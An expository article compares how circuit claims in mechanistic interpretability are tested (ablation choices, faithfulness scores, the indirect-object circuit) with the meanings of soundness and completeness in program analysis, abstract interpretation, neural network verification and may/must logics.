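# Soundness and completeness in claims about neural network mechanisms

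## Neural network circuits and how they are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that explains what a neural network does by describing its parts and how they work together. Its typical product is a circuit, a small set of the network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who found it, produces one behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark correctly or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Program analysis, an older branch of computer science, deals with a similar problem for ordinary software and has exact terms for what a claim about a program covers. Claims about circuits are usually less exact, and it can take some work to tell which inputs they cover.

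### Networks and transformers

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. It consists of layers, and each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear operation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so a trained network is a single function. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute, and they change with every input.

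Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way suited to analyzing its parts. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding turns each token into a vector. Each token position then has a running total, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and the ones before it, then adds in a transformed mix of their contents. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. At the end, an unembedding converts the running total into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to be the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI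 model on which much of this research relies, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

Since the components only ever add to the stream, its final state is a plain sum:

final stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

An experimenter can therefore subtract one component's contribution and add another in its place. However, the contributions are not independent, because changing an early one alters the input to every later component.

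### What a circuit is

The same sum lets us draw the network as a graph. Each attention head and MLP layer is a node, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that takes its output as input. A circuit is a subgraph of this computation graph. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph "responsible for some behavior". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines it more cautiously, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The paper acknowledges that this definition depends on the method, since drawing the graph or measuring success differently may produce a different circuit.

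In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which leaves circuits small enough to draw in full. The nodes in these circuits are smaller than whole attention heads, and some are single neurons. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotes, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

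A proposed circuit is a hypothesis about how the network does a task, and it needs to be tested. Gao and colleagues froze each node outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data, and the model still did the task almost perfectly. They also ran the reverse test. When they deleted the few nodes inside the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance collapsed.

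### Ablation and faithfulness

Freezing a node in this way is an ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with another value to see what changes. The choice of value matters. GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification. Suppose one late attention head adds to the stream a vector encoding both that a name comes next and that the name is Mary.

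- Zero ablation replaces the vector with zeros, and both facts disappear. Zero is an arbitrary value, however, and later components may depend on the head's usual average output. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- Mean ablation replaces the vector with the head's average output over a reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. The average still encodes that a name comes next, but no longer which one.
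- Resample ablation uses the head's output on a single other input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The replacement now carries real information about the wrong names.

Resample ablation, also called activation patching, takes three runs. The experimenter runs the model on the original prompt, then on the altered prompt while storing the activations. Finally, they repeat the original run with the stored activation swapped in and let everything downstream compute as usual.

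Researchers test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. Let M(x) be the full network's output on input x, and C(x) the output when only the circuit computes normally. Faithfulness is how closely C reproduces M. Wang and colleagues measured it by the logit difference, which in the example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The full model's average logit difference was 3.56 over sentences from 15 templates. Their circuit of 26 attention heads came within 0.46 of that, so they credit it with 87% of the model's performance. They ablated only attention heads and left all the MLP layers running. They also set two further criteria, completeness and minimality, and gave both terms their own definitions.

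The 87% score changed when Miller and colleagues re-measured the same circuit with small changes of method. Resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which is arguably the closest match to the original hypothesis, gave a median well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Researchers also differ on what counts as ablating "everything outside the circuit". Some keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, while others keep only the connections that their method selected. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in a copying task.

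A second experiment by Miller and colleagues is evidence against explaining this as measurement error around a true score. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained, so they knew the right answer. At each position, the program computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge in the network carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input of a given length. Resample ablation therefore replaces that information with an identical copy, which changes nothing, so the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the edge. Each circuit is correct for its own ablation. A faithfulness score therefore describes a circuit and an ablation together, and no circuit is best until the ablation is specified.

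Different circuits can also score highly on the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for subgraphs that do the indirect-object task with everything else set to zero. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both reached 100% accuracy but shared only 96 edges. This accuracy measure is lenient because it counts a prompt as correct whenever the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one. Ranking circuits by score can also be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size from the same automated search method and reports cases where the more faithful circuit behaves worse on held-out test prompts.

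### The comparison with compiled programs

People in this field often compare their work with reverse engineering, in which a programmer takes a compiled program, a long string of machine instructions, and reconstructs readable source code from it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares the weights to the compiled program, the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs, and a neuron (or a direction in activation space) to a variable. Nobody could try every input to a large program, but a programmer can understand its behaviour on all of them because the code is a finite description of that behaviour. Olah hopes weights can be understood in the same way. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* raises a limit of the comparison. Ordinary software goes from a plan to source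 code to a compiled program, whereas training goes straight from an objective to weights. Because there was never any source code, a proposed explanation can't be checked against an original, except in artificial cases like the compiled transformer above.

Program analysis aims to establish facts about all runs of a program without running them all. Test runs can reveal a bug, but they generally cannot show that there is none, because the program may behave differently on the next input. A static analyser examines the code instead. For example, a program might divide by x·x + 1, where x can be any integer. Test runs cannot cover every integer, but an analyser that tracks only the signs of numbers can derive that a square is never negative, so adding one makes it positive and the program never divides by zero. Such tools have to approximate, since Turing and Rice proved that no algorithm can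 settle every interesting question about the behaviour of every program. Analysts call a tool sound if nothing it rules out can happen in any run.

### Three readings of one sentence

The claim "this circuit performs indirect object identification" is ambiguous about which inputs C(x) should match M(x) on, what values the ablated components take, and how close the match must be. Let d(x) be the distance between the two outputs, under any chosen measure, and let δ be the largest distance that still counts as a match. Even when the ablation and δ are fixed, the claim has three readings.

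| Reading | What it asserts | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Some input | d(x) ≤ δ for at least one x in the domain | A failure on every x in the domain |
| Most inputs | For x drawn from a named distribution, d(x) is at most δ on average, or for a stated share of draws | A large enough sample |
| Every input | d(x) ≤ δ for each x in the domain | A single x |

The published circuit can pass on one reading and fail on another. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested it by resample ablation, combining 1,000 task sentences with 1,000 altered ones to make a million pairs. They measured distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The smallest value was 0.03, so the circuit and the model agree almost exactly on at least one pair, and the "some input" reading is true. But that reading is easy to satisfy. As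 *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out, a circuit's function can be far from the model's and still happen to cross it at the one input under study.

The 87% figure supports a claim about "most inputs" in the version that concerns averages. In an average, prompts where the circuit overshoots the model can offset prompts where it falls short. When Miller and colleagues scored prompts individually, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and they concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts. A claim about a share of inputs is more informative, and testing it takes a manageable number of samples. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 independent samples are enough to give, with 95% probability, an upper bound on the distance between the circuit's and the model's outputs that holds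 for 95% of draws.

It is easy to slide from this reading to the next. Chen and colleagues call a circuit faithful if its accuracy over a distribution of prompts falls at most ε below the full model's, and they infer that it is then faithful, to the same tolerance, on any subset of those prompts. That does not follow from the definition. Suppose the model gets 100 prompts right and the circuit gets 99 of them. The drop is one percentage point over the whole set, but on the subset that contains only the failed prompt it is total. (The theorem they go on to prove assumes a bound on the logits for every prompt, and under that assumption the inference does hold.)

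The circuit does badly on the "every input" reading. The average divergence over the million pairs was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64, and many of the worst sentences involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Some of the divergence may arise because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso mixed sentences more freely than the original dataset did, so the altered sentence could have a different object and place. But with resample ablation, "every input" has to include the altered inputs too, and the true maximum could be higher than 14.64 because that figure comes from a sample.

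Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the universal reading out in full, for image-processing networks. In slightly simplified notation, their condition is:

for every z in Z: ‖C(z | everything outside the circuit = α) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ

Here Z is the domain (in their case, a set of small regions around chosen images), α is the list of fixed values for the ablated components, and δ is the tolerance. The line can be true or false only if all three are specified.

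## Soundness and completeness in program analysis

A program might set a variable x to 0 and then add 2 to it each time the user asks. When it stops, x can be 0 or any positive even number. This set is definite, but nobody can list it by running the program because it is infinite. Analysts define soundness and completeness by comparing the set S of a program's real behaviours with the set R that an analysis reports as possible. The analysis is sound for that program if S ⊆ R, which means that R includes every real behaviour. R is then called an over-approximation because it may also include behaviours that never occur.

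Suppose an analysis reports that x is 0 or more. If the analysis is sound, the program never ends with x = −1. A sound report can still allow values that no run produces, such as x = 3 in this program. A report that x could be any integer would also be sound, but it would be useless. The first report is more precise, meaning that its R adds less to S.

If completeness meant the reverse inclusion, R ⊆ S, a sound and complete analysis would report exactly the real set. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025), the source of the even-number program, calls that property exactness. No interesting analysis has it for all programs. Completeness usually means something weaker, and defining it takes some notation.

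### Abstraction and concretization

Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out the theory of abstract interpretation in 1977. The idea is to calculate with short descriptions of sets instead of the sets themselves. An analyst first fixes a stock of descriptions, called an abstract domain (it contains descriptions, not inputs). In the interval domain, each description is a pair [l, u] that stands for all numbers from l to u. Two functions connect sets and descriptions:

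- The abstraction function α takes a set to the tightest description that covers it. For example, α({1, 3, 7}) = [1, 7].
- The concretization function γ takes a description to the set of everything that fits it. Over the integers, γ([1, 7]) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7}.

Going from a set to its description and back can add members, here 2, 4, 5 and 6, but never removes any. Some collections of descriptions have no suitable α. For example, if the only sign descriptions are "zero or more", "zero or less" and "anything", the first two fit the set {0} equally well, so neither is the tightest. Møller and Schwartzbach show that an analysis built on these descriptions can become less precise when it uses more information about the program.

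Let S be the real set and A the description the analysis returns. The symbol ⊑ means "is at least as tight as", which for intervals is containment.

soundness: α(S) ⊑ A, or equivalently S ⊆ γ(A)

completeness: α(S) = A

exactness: S = γ(A)

So a complete analysis returns the best description available in its domain, losing only the precision that the abstraction itself discards. (Møller and Schwartzbach use "complete" for A ⊑ α(S) alone and "sound and complete" for the equality, but they note that much of the literature assumes soundness and calls the equality completeness.) For the even-number program, the interval from 0 to infinity is complete because no tighter interval covers all the even numbers, but it is not exact because it also covers the odd ones.

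An analysis can be complete in this sense even if its descriptions are uninformative. For example, if an abstract domain's only description is "anything", the analysis is sound and complete for every program, because it always returns the best description the domain has.

Analysts prove soundness one operation at a time. Let f be an operation on values, such as addition, and let f# be its counterpart on descriptions. The counterpart is sound if, for every set X,

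α(f(X)) ⊑ f#(α(X))

On the left, the program runs first and the analyst then abstracts the result, while on the right, the analyst abstracts the inputs first and then calculates with descriptions. Sound operations stay sound when chained, so a tool builder can prove the condition once for each basic operation and then apply the tool to any program made of them. Complete operations also stay complete when chained, but they are rarer. With signs as descriptions, multiplication is complete because the signs of two factors determine the sign of the product. Addition is not complete, because the sum of 5 and −3 is positive but "positive plus negative" could have any sign.

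### An interval that is too wide

Let x be any number in [0, 1] and consider the expression x − x. Its value is always 0. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, draws it as a tiny network in which one node negates x and another adds the result to x. Interval arithmetic takes the nodes in order:

−x lies in [−1, 0]

x + (−x) lies in [0 + (−1), 1 + 0] = [−1, 1]

The actual set is {0}, and the tightest interval that describes it is [0, 0]. The analysis's answer, [−1, 1], is sound because it contains that interval, but incomplete because it is wider, so the analysis is imprecise here.

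Each step is correct by itself. The values of −x fill [−1, 0], and two unrelated numbers, one from [0, 1] and one from [−1, 0], can add up to anything in [−1, 1]. The analysis loses precision because a pair of intervals does not record that one number is the negative of the other. Richer abstract domains record such relations but need more computation per step. The zonotope domain, for example, represents x as 0.5 + 0.5ε, where ε is an unknown between −1 and 1. Then −x is −0.5 − 0.5ε, and the sum is exactly 0.

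The same arithmetic works on a real network component. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a unit that computes ReLU(2a − b), where a and b each lie in [0, 1]. The sum is smallest at a = 0, b = 1 and largest at a = 1, b = 0, so it lies in [−1, 2]. Since ReLU never decreases as its input grows, it is enough to apply it to the two endpoints:

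[max(0, −1), max(0, 2)] = [0, 2]

This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs. It also loses nothing, because the unit's output really does take every value from 0 to 2.

Interval analysis loses precision when several units depend on the same input. Albarghouthi gives the example of two ReLU units that both copy x. For x in [0, 1] their outputs are always equal, so the real pairs of outputs lie on the diagonal of a square, but the intervals allow the whole square. If a later unit subtracts one output from the other, the analysis again gives [−1, 1], although the difference is always 0. Real networks reuse values this way all the time, and interval bounds on them are often far too wide.

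Interval bounds can still be tight enough to prove, for example, that an image classifier's answer stays the same when each pixel gets up to 0.1 brighter or darker. The altered images form a box, with one interval per pixel, and the analyst propagates these intervals through the network to get bounds on each label's score. If the lower bound for the right label is above the upper bounds for all the others, the classifier is right on every image in the box. If the bounds overlap, the analysis is inconclusive, because the classifier may still be right on every image.

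### False alarms

An analyser raises an alarm when the claim it is checking does not follow from the description it has computed. "x − x never exceeds 0.5" is true, but it does not follow from the interval [−1, 1], so interval analysis raises a false alarm. *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation*, by Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, describes a complete analysis as one that cannot raise such false alarms. This holds only if the abstract domain can express the claim. An interval can express "x is at least 0" but not "x is never 3", so a complete interval analysis of the even-number program will still raise a false alarm about 3.

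Completeness can also depend on the inputs. Bruni and colleagues analyse a program that computes the absolute value of an integer. If the inputs are all the odd integers, the real outputs are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and their tightest interval starts at 1. But the analysis first has to describe the inputs by an interval, and the only interval that covers every odd integer contains all integers, including 0. The computed output interval therefore starts at 0. If the program then divides by the result, the analyser warns of a division by zero that cannot happen. If the inputs are only the negative odd integers, the input interval ends at −1, the output interval starts at 1 and the false alarm disappears. Bruni and colleagues call completeness on a particular set of inputs local completeness.

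Global completeness is mostly unattainable. Bruni and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, for every nontrivial abstraction, there is some program on which every sound analysis using that abstraction produces a false alarm. The trivial abstractions either discard nothing or make all programs indistinguishable.

### Why analysers approximate

For ordinary programs, Rice's theorem of 1953 rules out an analyser that answers correctly for every program. Møller and Schwartzbach illustrate it with the question of whether a variable keeps the same value on every run. Suppose an analyser could always answer this correctly. We could run it on a program that sets x to 17, simulates a second program, and sets x to 18 if the simulation finishes. The variable stays at 17 exactly when the second program runs forever, so the analyser could decide whether any program halts. Turing proved that no algorithm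 can do this.

An automatic tool must therefore fail on some programs. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation* lists the ways it can fail: it can run forever, miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Static analysers usually accept false alarms. According to Cousot and Cousot's *Compositional Separate Modular Static Analysis of Programs by Abstract Interpretation*, an analysis typically leaves 5% of possible errors undecided. They consider this tolerable for most commercial software, but in a very large safety-critical program, 5% may be far too many to check by hand.

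Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed neural network. It concerns algorithms that have to work for all programs, including those with loops that may never end. One pass through a network always ends, because, as Albarghouthi points out, network graphs have no real loops, and even a recurrent network, which processes a sequence item by item, repeats its step a number of times fixed by the length of the input. There are also finitely many inputs, because a computer stores each one in a limited number of bits. An algorithm can therefore settle any checkable question about a fixed network's outputs by running the network on every input.

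Trying every input can take far too much computation. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10⁷⁰ possible prompts of just 15 tokens. There are better methods, at least for networks built from ReLU units. Each unit is either on and outputs its sum, or off and outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard solvers can handle it exactly. But n units that could be in either state give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Albarghouthi notes that the exact approach typically means solving an NP-complete problem, for which the known algorithms can take exponential time in the worst case. Intervals can also reduce the number of combinations, because a unit has only one possible state if its range of possible sums lies entirely above or entirely below zero.

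The benchmarks in a yearly contest for network verification tools show roughly what size of network these tools are tested on. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small has, though some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change. The contest's vision transformers are far smaller, at 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them to two or three layers and replaced one of the usual normalization steps, because attention involves harder nonlinear operations than ReLU does.

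### Two opposite uses of "sound"

The term "sound" comes from logic, where a deductive system is sound if it proves only valid arguments. Møller and Schwartzbach apply it to software tools, calling a tool sound if it never gives an incorrect result, although it may answer "maybe". Which errors this rules out depends on which answers count as results. For a verifier, the result that matters is "no violation", so a sound verifier misses no violations. For an automated testing tool, it is "here is a bug", so a sound testing tool raises no false alarms.

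A single tool can be sound in one sense and unsound in the other. Suppose a program divides by x − x + 0.5, with x in [0, 1]. The divisor is always 0.5, but interval analysis puts it in [−0.5, 1.5] and warns of a possible division by zero. The analyser is sound as a verifier, because it would also warn of a real division by zero, but unsound as a bug finder, because this bug does not exist. A tool that runs the program on a thousand random inputs and reports only actual crashes is sound as a bug finder but unsound as a verifier, because it may miss a crash on an untested input. Cousot counts debugging as unsound because it leaves out some executions.

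Not all papers on bug finders follow the second usage. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, uses "soundness" for the ability to detect every error of a certain class, which is the verifier's sense. Readers therefore have to check whether a "sound bug finder" is one that misses no bugs or one that raises no false alarms.

Each guarantee has a formal counterpart in logic. In Hoare logic, the older of the two, a statement about a program gives a set that includes every state the program can reach from a given start. O'Hearn's incorrectness logic reverses the inclusion, so the program can reach every state in the set. As Bruni and colleagues explain, a violation found in O'Hearn's set is therefore real, but finding none does not show that the program is correct. In the course note *May Analysis*, "sound" and "complete" similarly swap meanings between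 analyses of what a program may do and analyses of what it must do.

Xie and colleagues do not think soundness is always worth having. They weigh missed errors against computing time and the time users lose on spurious warnings, and they expect unsound tools to appear before sound ones in almost every area. They use type checking as a historical example. The designers of C and C++ deliberately left the type systems unsound, and Java, the first widely used language with a type system intended to be sound, did not appear until the mid-1990s. Many analysers for real languages are still deliberately unsound on a few language features that are hard to analyse, a compromise some researchers call soundiness.

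### Verifiers that never answer "unknown"

Researchers who verify neural networks use "complete" in yet another sense. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives the standard definitions. A verifier is sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples are genuine. It is complete if, for any network, it produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Soundness here rules out both missed violations and false alarms, but a sound verifier can still answer "unknown" unless it is also complete.

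This property is different from completeness in abstract interpretation. An abstract domain whose only description is "anything" is complete in that sense, but a verifier built on it would return "unknown" for every nontrivial question.

Many complete verifiers use branch and bound, which computes bounds and, if they are inconclusive, splits the problem and tries again on each part. For example, a verifier might need to prove that x − x never exceeds 0.3 for x in [0, 1]. The first interval it computes, [−1, 1], is too wide. Splitting the input range in half gives [−0.5, 0.5] on each half, which is still too wide. Splitting it into quarters gives [−0.25, 0.25] on each quarter, which proves the claim. But the contest's vision transformers take 3,072 input numbers, and halving the range of each number just once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

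Splitting the inputs also has a limit in principle. Interval arithmetic can't prove that x − x is at most 0 on [0, 1], however finely we cut the interval, because every piece has some width. For ReLU networks, a verifier can instead split on the units, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases until only linear problems remain, and then solve those exactly. PyRAT's developers call their tool, which was in the 2025 contest, complete for ReLU networks because it always returns true or false given enough time.

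A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. In the contest, each vision-transformer question had a limit of 100 seconds, and a complete verifier that ran out of time scored zero, the same as one that answered "unknown". A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. When tools disagreed, the organizers, Kaulen and colleagues, accepted a claimed violation only if the tool supplied an input that produced it. A single input cannot confirm that a property always holds. One entrant, SobolBox, concluded that properties held by sampling inputs and searching near the extremes, and its developer labelled the result high-confidence but unsound.

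Cousot points out that a method can also be sound for a model of a system but unsound for the system itself. Textbook interval arithmetic assumes real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step, so a bound proved for a network on paper can fail slightly when the network runs on a machine. PyRAT's developers therefore state separately that their bounds allow for rounding.

The main senses of the two words are these:

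| Word and setting | What it requires | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, for a static analyser or program verifier | The reported set includes everything that can happen | A missed violation |
| Sound, for a testing tool or bug finder (common use) | Every reported bug occurs on some real run | A false alarm |
| Sound, for a bug finder as Xie and colleagues use it | The tool detects every error of a stated class | A missed bug |
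| Sound, for a neural network verifier | Every proof is valid and every counterexample is genuine | A wrong verdict in either direction |
| Complete, in abstract interpretation | The result is the tightest description in the abstract domain: α(S) = A | A looser description than necessary, as with [−1, 1] for x − x |
| Complete, for a neural network verifier | A proof or a counterexample for any network, in finite time | "Unknown", or a run that never ends |

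## May claims and must claims

Verifiers make what program analysts call may claims, and bug finders make must claims. A may claim lists everything that can happen, and perhaps some things that cannot, so anything missing from the list never happens. A must claim lists only things that happen on some actual run, and perhaps not all of them. *Compositional May-Must Program Analysis* (Godefroid, Nori and colleagues, 2010) defines both exactly and describes SMASH, a Microsoft tool that computes them together.

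Their opening example is a fragment of C code with two pointers, p and q, which are variables that hold addresses in memory. The code does three things:

1. It stores 4 at the address in p.
2. It stores 5 at the address in q.
3. It checks that the address in p still holds 4.

The check fails if p and q are aliases, meaning they hold the same address. A may-alias analysis lists every pair of pointers that could be aliases in some run. It over-approximates to save time, so the list may include p and q even if they are never aliases. But if the pair is not on the list, p and q are never aliases and the check always succeeds. A must-alias analysis, as Godefroid and colleagues use the term, lists pairs that are aliases in particular runs. If p and q are on that list, the check can fail. If they are not, they may still be aliases in a run the analysis did not cover.

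A may analysis therefore proves that a behavior is absent, whereas a must analysis proves that one is present. A may claim can be strong despite the word "may", because its useful part is the negative half, "this never happens", which holds for all inputs.

### Summaries of procedures

A large program consists of procedures, named blocks of code that other code can call. SMASH analyses one procedure at a time and stores its results as summaries. A state is an assignment of values to the variables, and each summary links a set A of states before the procedure runs to a set B of states after it finishes.

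- May summary: from every state in A, the procedure can finish only in B.
- Not-may summary: from no state in A can the procedure finish in B.
- Must summary: for every state in B, there is a state in A from which the procedure finishes in it.

SMASH stores may information as not-may summaries, which are may summaries with B replaced by its complement. For example, suppose a procedure returns i if i is positive and −i otherwise. Its not-may summary is that no i leads to a negative result. If the main program calls the procedure three times and raises an error when any result is negative, this one summary rules out the error for all three calls.

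SMASH turns each check into a query about whether a run that starts in P can finish in Q. The answer is "no" if a not-may summary's A contains P and its B contains Q, and "yes" if a must summary's A lies inside P and its B overlaps Q. No query can have both answers, because the must summary would guarantee a run that the not-may summary rules out. If no stored summary fits, SMASH analyses the procedure, and the answer may remain "unknown".

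### "Must" on all paths

Compiler writers had been using "must" in another sense for decades. The standard example, in the lecture slides of Nielson, Nielson and Hankin (2005), is available expressions analysis. It determines, for each point in a program, which expressions must already have been computed, and not later modified, on all paths to that point. A compiler can use this to avoid recomputing a·b, but only if every path has already computed it.

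Where paths meet, an all-paths must dataflow analysis keeps only the facts that hold on every incoming path, while a may analysis keeps any fact that holds on at least one. Møller and Schwartzbach give the example of a program that opens a file on one branch and leaves it closed on the other. Their may analysis reports {open, closed} after the branches join, whereas an all-paths must analysis could report neither state.

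An all-paths must claim is universal. "Every path has computed a·b" means the same as "no path gets here without computing a·b", so logically it belongs with the not-may summaries. But in SMASH a must claim is existential, because it is true if at least one run behaves as described. "p and q must alias" can therefore mean that they coincide on every run or on at least one.

The two senses are easy to confuse because both involve under-approximation. An available-expressions analysis may report only some of the expressions that are available on all paths, and SMASH's must analysis may report only some of the states that runs reach.

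### Incorrectness logic

O'Hearn's incorrectness logic, published in 2020, proves must claims. Its statements have the form [P] c [Q], where P is a set of starting states, c is a piece of code and Q is a set of results. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, a set of lecture slides, write it out next to Hoare's form {P} c {Q}:

{P} c {Q}: for every state in P, every state that c reaches from it is in Q

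[P] c [Q]: for every state in Q, there is a state in P from which c reaches it

O'Hearn's condition is the same as SMASH's must summary. De Vries and Koutavas had studied an equivalent condition in 2011 under the name reverse Hoare logic. O'Hearn added separate results for runs that end in an error.

For example, a program might start with y = 0, set y to 42 if x is even, and otherwise do nothing. In incorrectness logic, the result "y = 42" is invalid because it includes the state x = 1, y = 42, which the program never reaches. The result "y = 42 and x is even" is valid in incorrectness logic but invalid in Hoare logic, since y stays at 0 when x is odd.

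Someone who proves correctness can forget details along a path but has to keep track of every path. A proof of incorrectness can drop whole paths, which can save a lot of work, but has to keep the details along those that remain. If a loop adds 1 to x any number of times, starting from 0, an analyst can follow it for two rounds, conclude that x = 2 is reachable, and stop. A valid result can also be useless. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) points to O'Hearn's rule that the empty set is always a valid result, although it gives no information about any run.

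Under O'Hearn's principle of denial, a Hoare-style claim is false if it excludes a state that incorrectness logic shows is reachable. For example, *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* considers a loop that repeatedly raises or lowers x by 1 between 0 and 1000. Starting from 0 or 999, the logic derives that x can end at 0, 2 or 1000, which refutes the claim that x is never 2.

According to *Calculational Design of [In]Correctness Transformational Program Logics by Abstract Interpretation* (2023), incorrectness logic can confirm that a static analyser's alarm is true but cannot show that an alarm is false, because that would require proving that some state is unreachable. Many bug hunters can accept that limit. Bruni and Gori describe a company whose programmers make more than 100,000 code changes a week, where an analyser loses credibility if it reports slowly or raises false alarms.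 Incorrectness logic inspired practical bug finders such as Pulse and Pulse-X, according to *U-Turn* (2025).

Some must claims need two runs as their witness. Showing that a program leaks a secret, for instance, requires two runs that differ only in the secret but produce different public outputs. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) describes Murray's extension of incorrectness logic, which can prove such claims. Claims about influence generally have this form, since they compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

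Must also has a forward version, which holds if, from every state in A, the program can reach some state in B. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* calls this must-plus and the backward version, which SMASH uses, must-minus. Godefroid and colleagues say the choice makes little difference for their tool, because either version guarantees a run. The choice does matter for neural networks, because a trained network gives exactly one output for each input. "Every input in A can reach B" therefore means that every input in A ends in B, which is a universal claim about A.

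### Static and dynamic slices

May and must claims can also be about which parts of a program matter. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) defines a slice as a program made by deleting statements from the original so that chosen variables still have the right values at a chosen line, on every input for which the original program halts. This is now called a static slice. No algorithm can always find the smallest one, because it would have to determine whether the code before a given statement ever finishes. Slicing tools follow every possible dependence between statements, so they may keep more statements than necessary. A static slice thus supports a may claim about influence, because deleting everything outside it never changes the chosen values.

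Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, required a slice to agree with the original program on only one input. They were interested in debugging, where a programmer usually wants to explain one particular failure. Their example is a sorting program with two nested loops, run on the list (2, 4). The dynamic slice for the second element consists of two instructions, one to read the list and one to print it. The slice gives the right value because the list is already in order, but on (4, 2) it would print 2 as the second element instead of 4.

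*A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) compares static and dynamic slices of one program. A loop counts i from 1 to n, setting x to 17 when i is even and to 18 when i is odd, and then the program prints x. The static slice for x is the whole program. The dynamic slice for n = 2 drops the assignment of 18, because the second pass overwrites it. But when n = 3, the original program prints 18 and that dynamic slice prints 17.

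A dynamic slice is closer to a must claim because an actual run supports it. The run shows that the shortened program can agree with the original, though Binkley and Gallagher note in *Program Slicing* that the slice applies only to the input used in that run. The run does not show that every statement in the slice was needed. Korel and Laski's method also follows dependences and may keep too many statements, so even a dynamic slice can over-approximate what mattered in its one run.

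### How SMASH combines the two

Godefroid and colleagues tested SMASH on 69 Windows Vista device drivers totaling 342,000 lines of code. They checked 85 properties, such as rules about the order in which a driver may call certain functions. Not every property applied to every driver, which left 2,301 checks, each limited to 30 minutes. They compared SMASH with DASH, which also combines may and must analysis but does not store reusable summaries of procedures.

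| | DASH | SMASH |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 117 hours | 44 hours |
| Time-outs | 61 | 9 |
| Proofs | 2,176 | 2,228 |
| Bugs | 64 | 64 |

The summaries led to 52 more proofs but revealed no additional bugs. SMASH still timed out on 9 checks because it could not find the right invariant, a fact that stays true through every round of a loop.

To find out where the gain came from, Godefroid and colleagues also used 16 of the drivers to test versions that stored only one kind of summary. The running times add up to about 55 hours with no summaries, 41 with only not-may summaries, 29 with only must summaries and 8 with both. Storing both was much faster than storing either alone because each kind helps to compute the other.

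Suppose SMASH is checking whether a procedure foo can return 1 when its argument i is 0. If its other argument, j, is positive, foo calls a complicated procedure, bar, and returns bar's result plus 1. Otherwise it returns i + 1. SMASH already has a not-may summary for bar, the universal claim that it never returns 0 when i is 0, so the branch through bar cannot produce a 1. This shortens the search for a witness, because SMASH can skip the many paths inside bar. It tries the other branch and finds that any j of 0 or less makes foo return 1.

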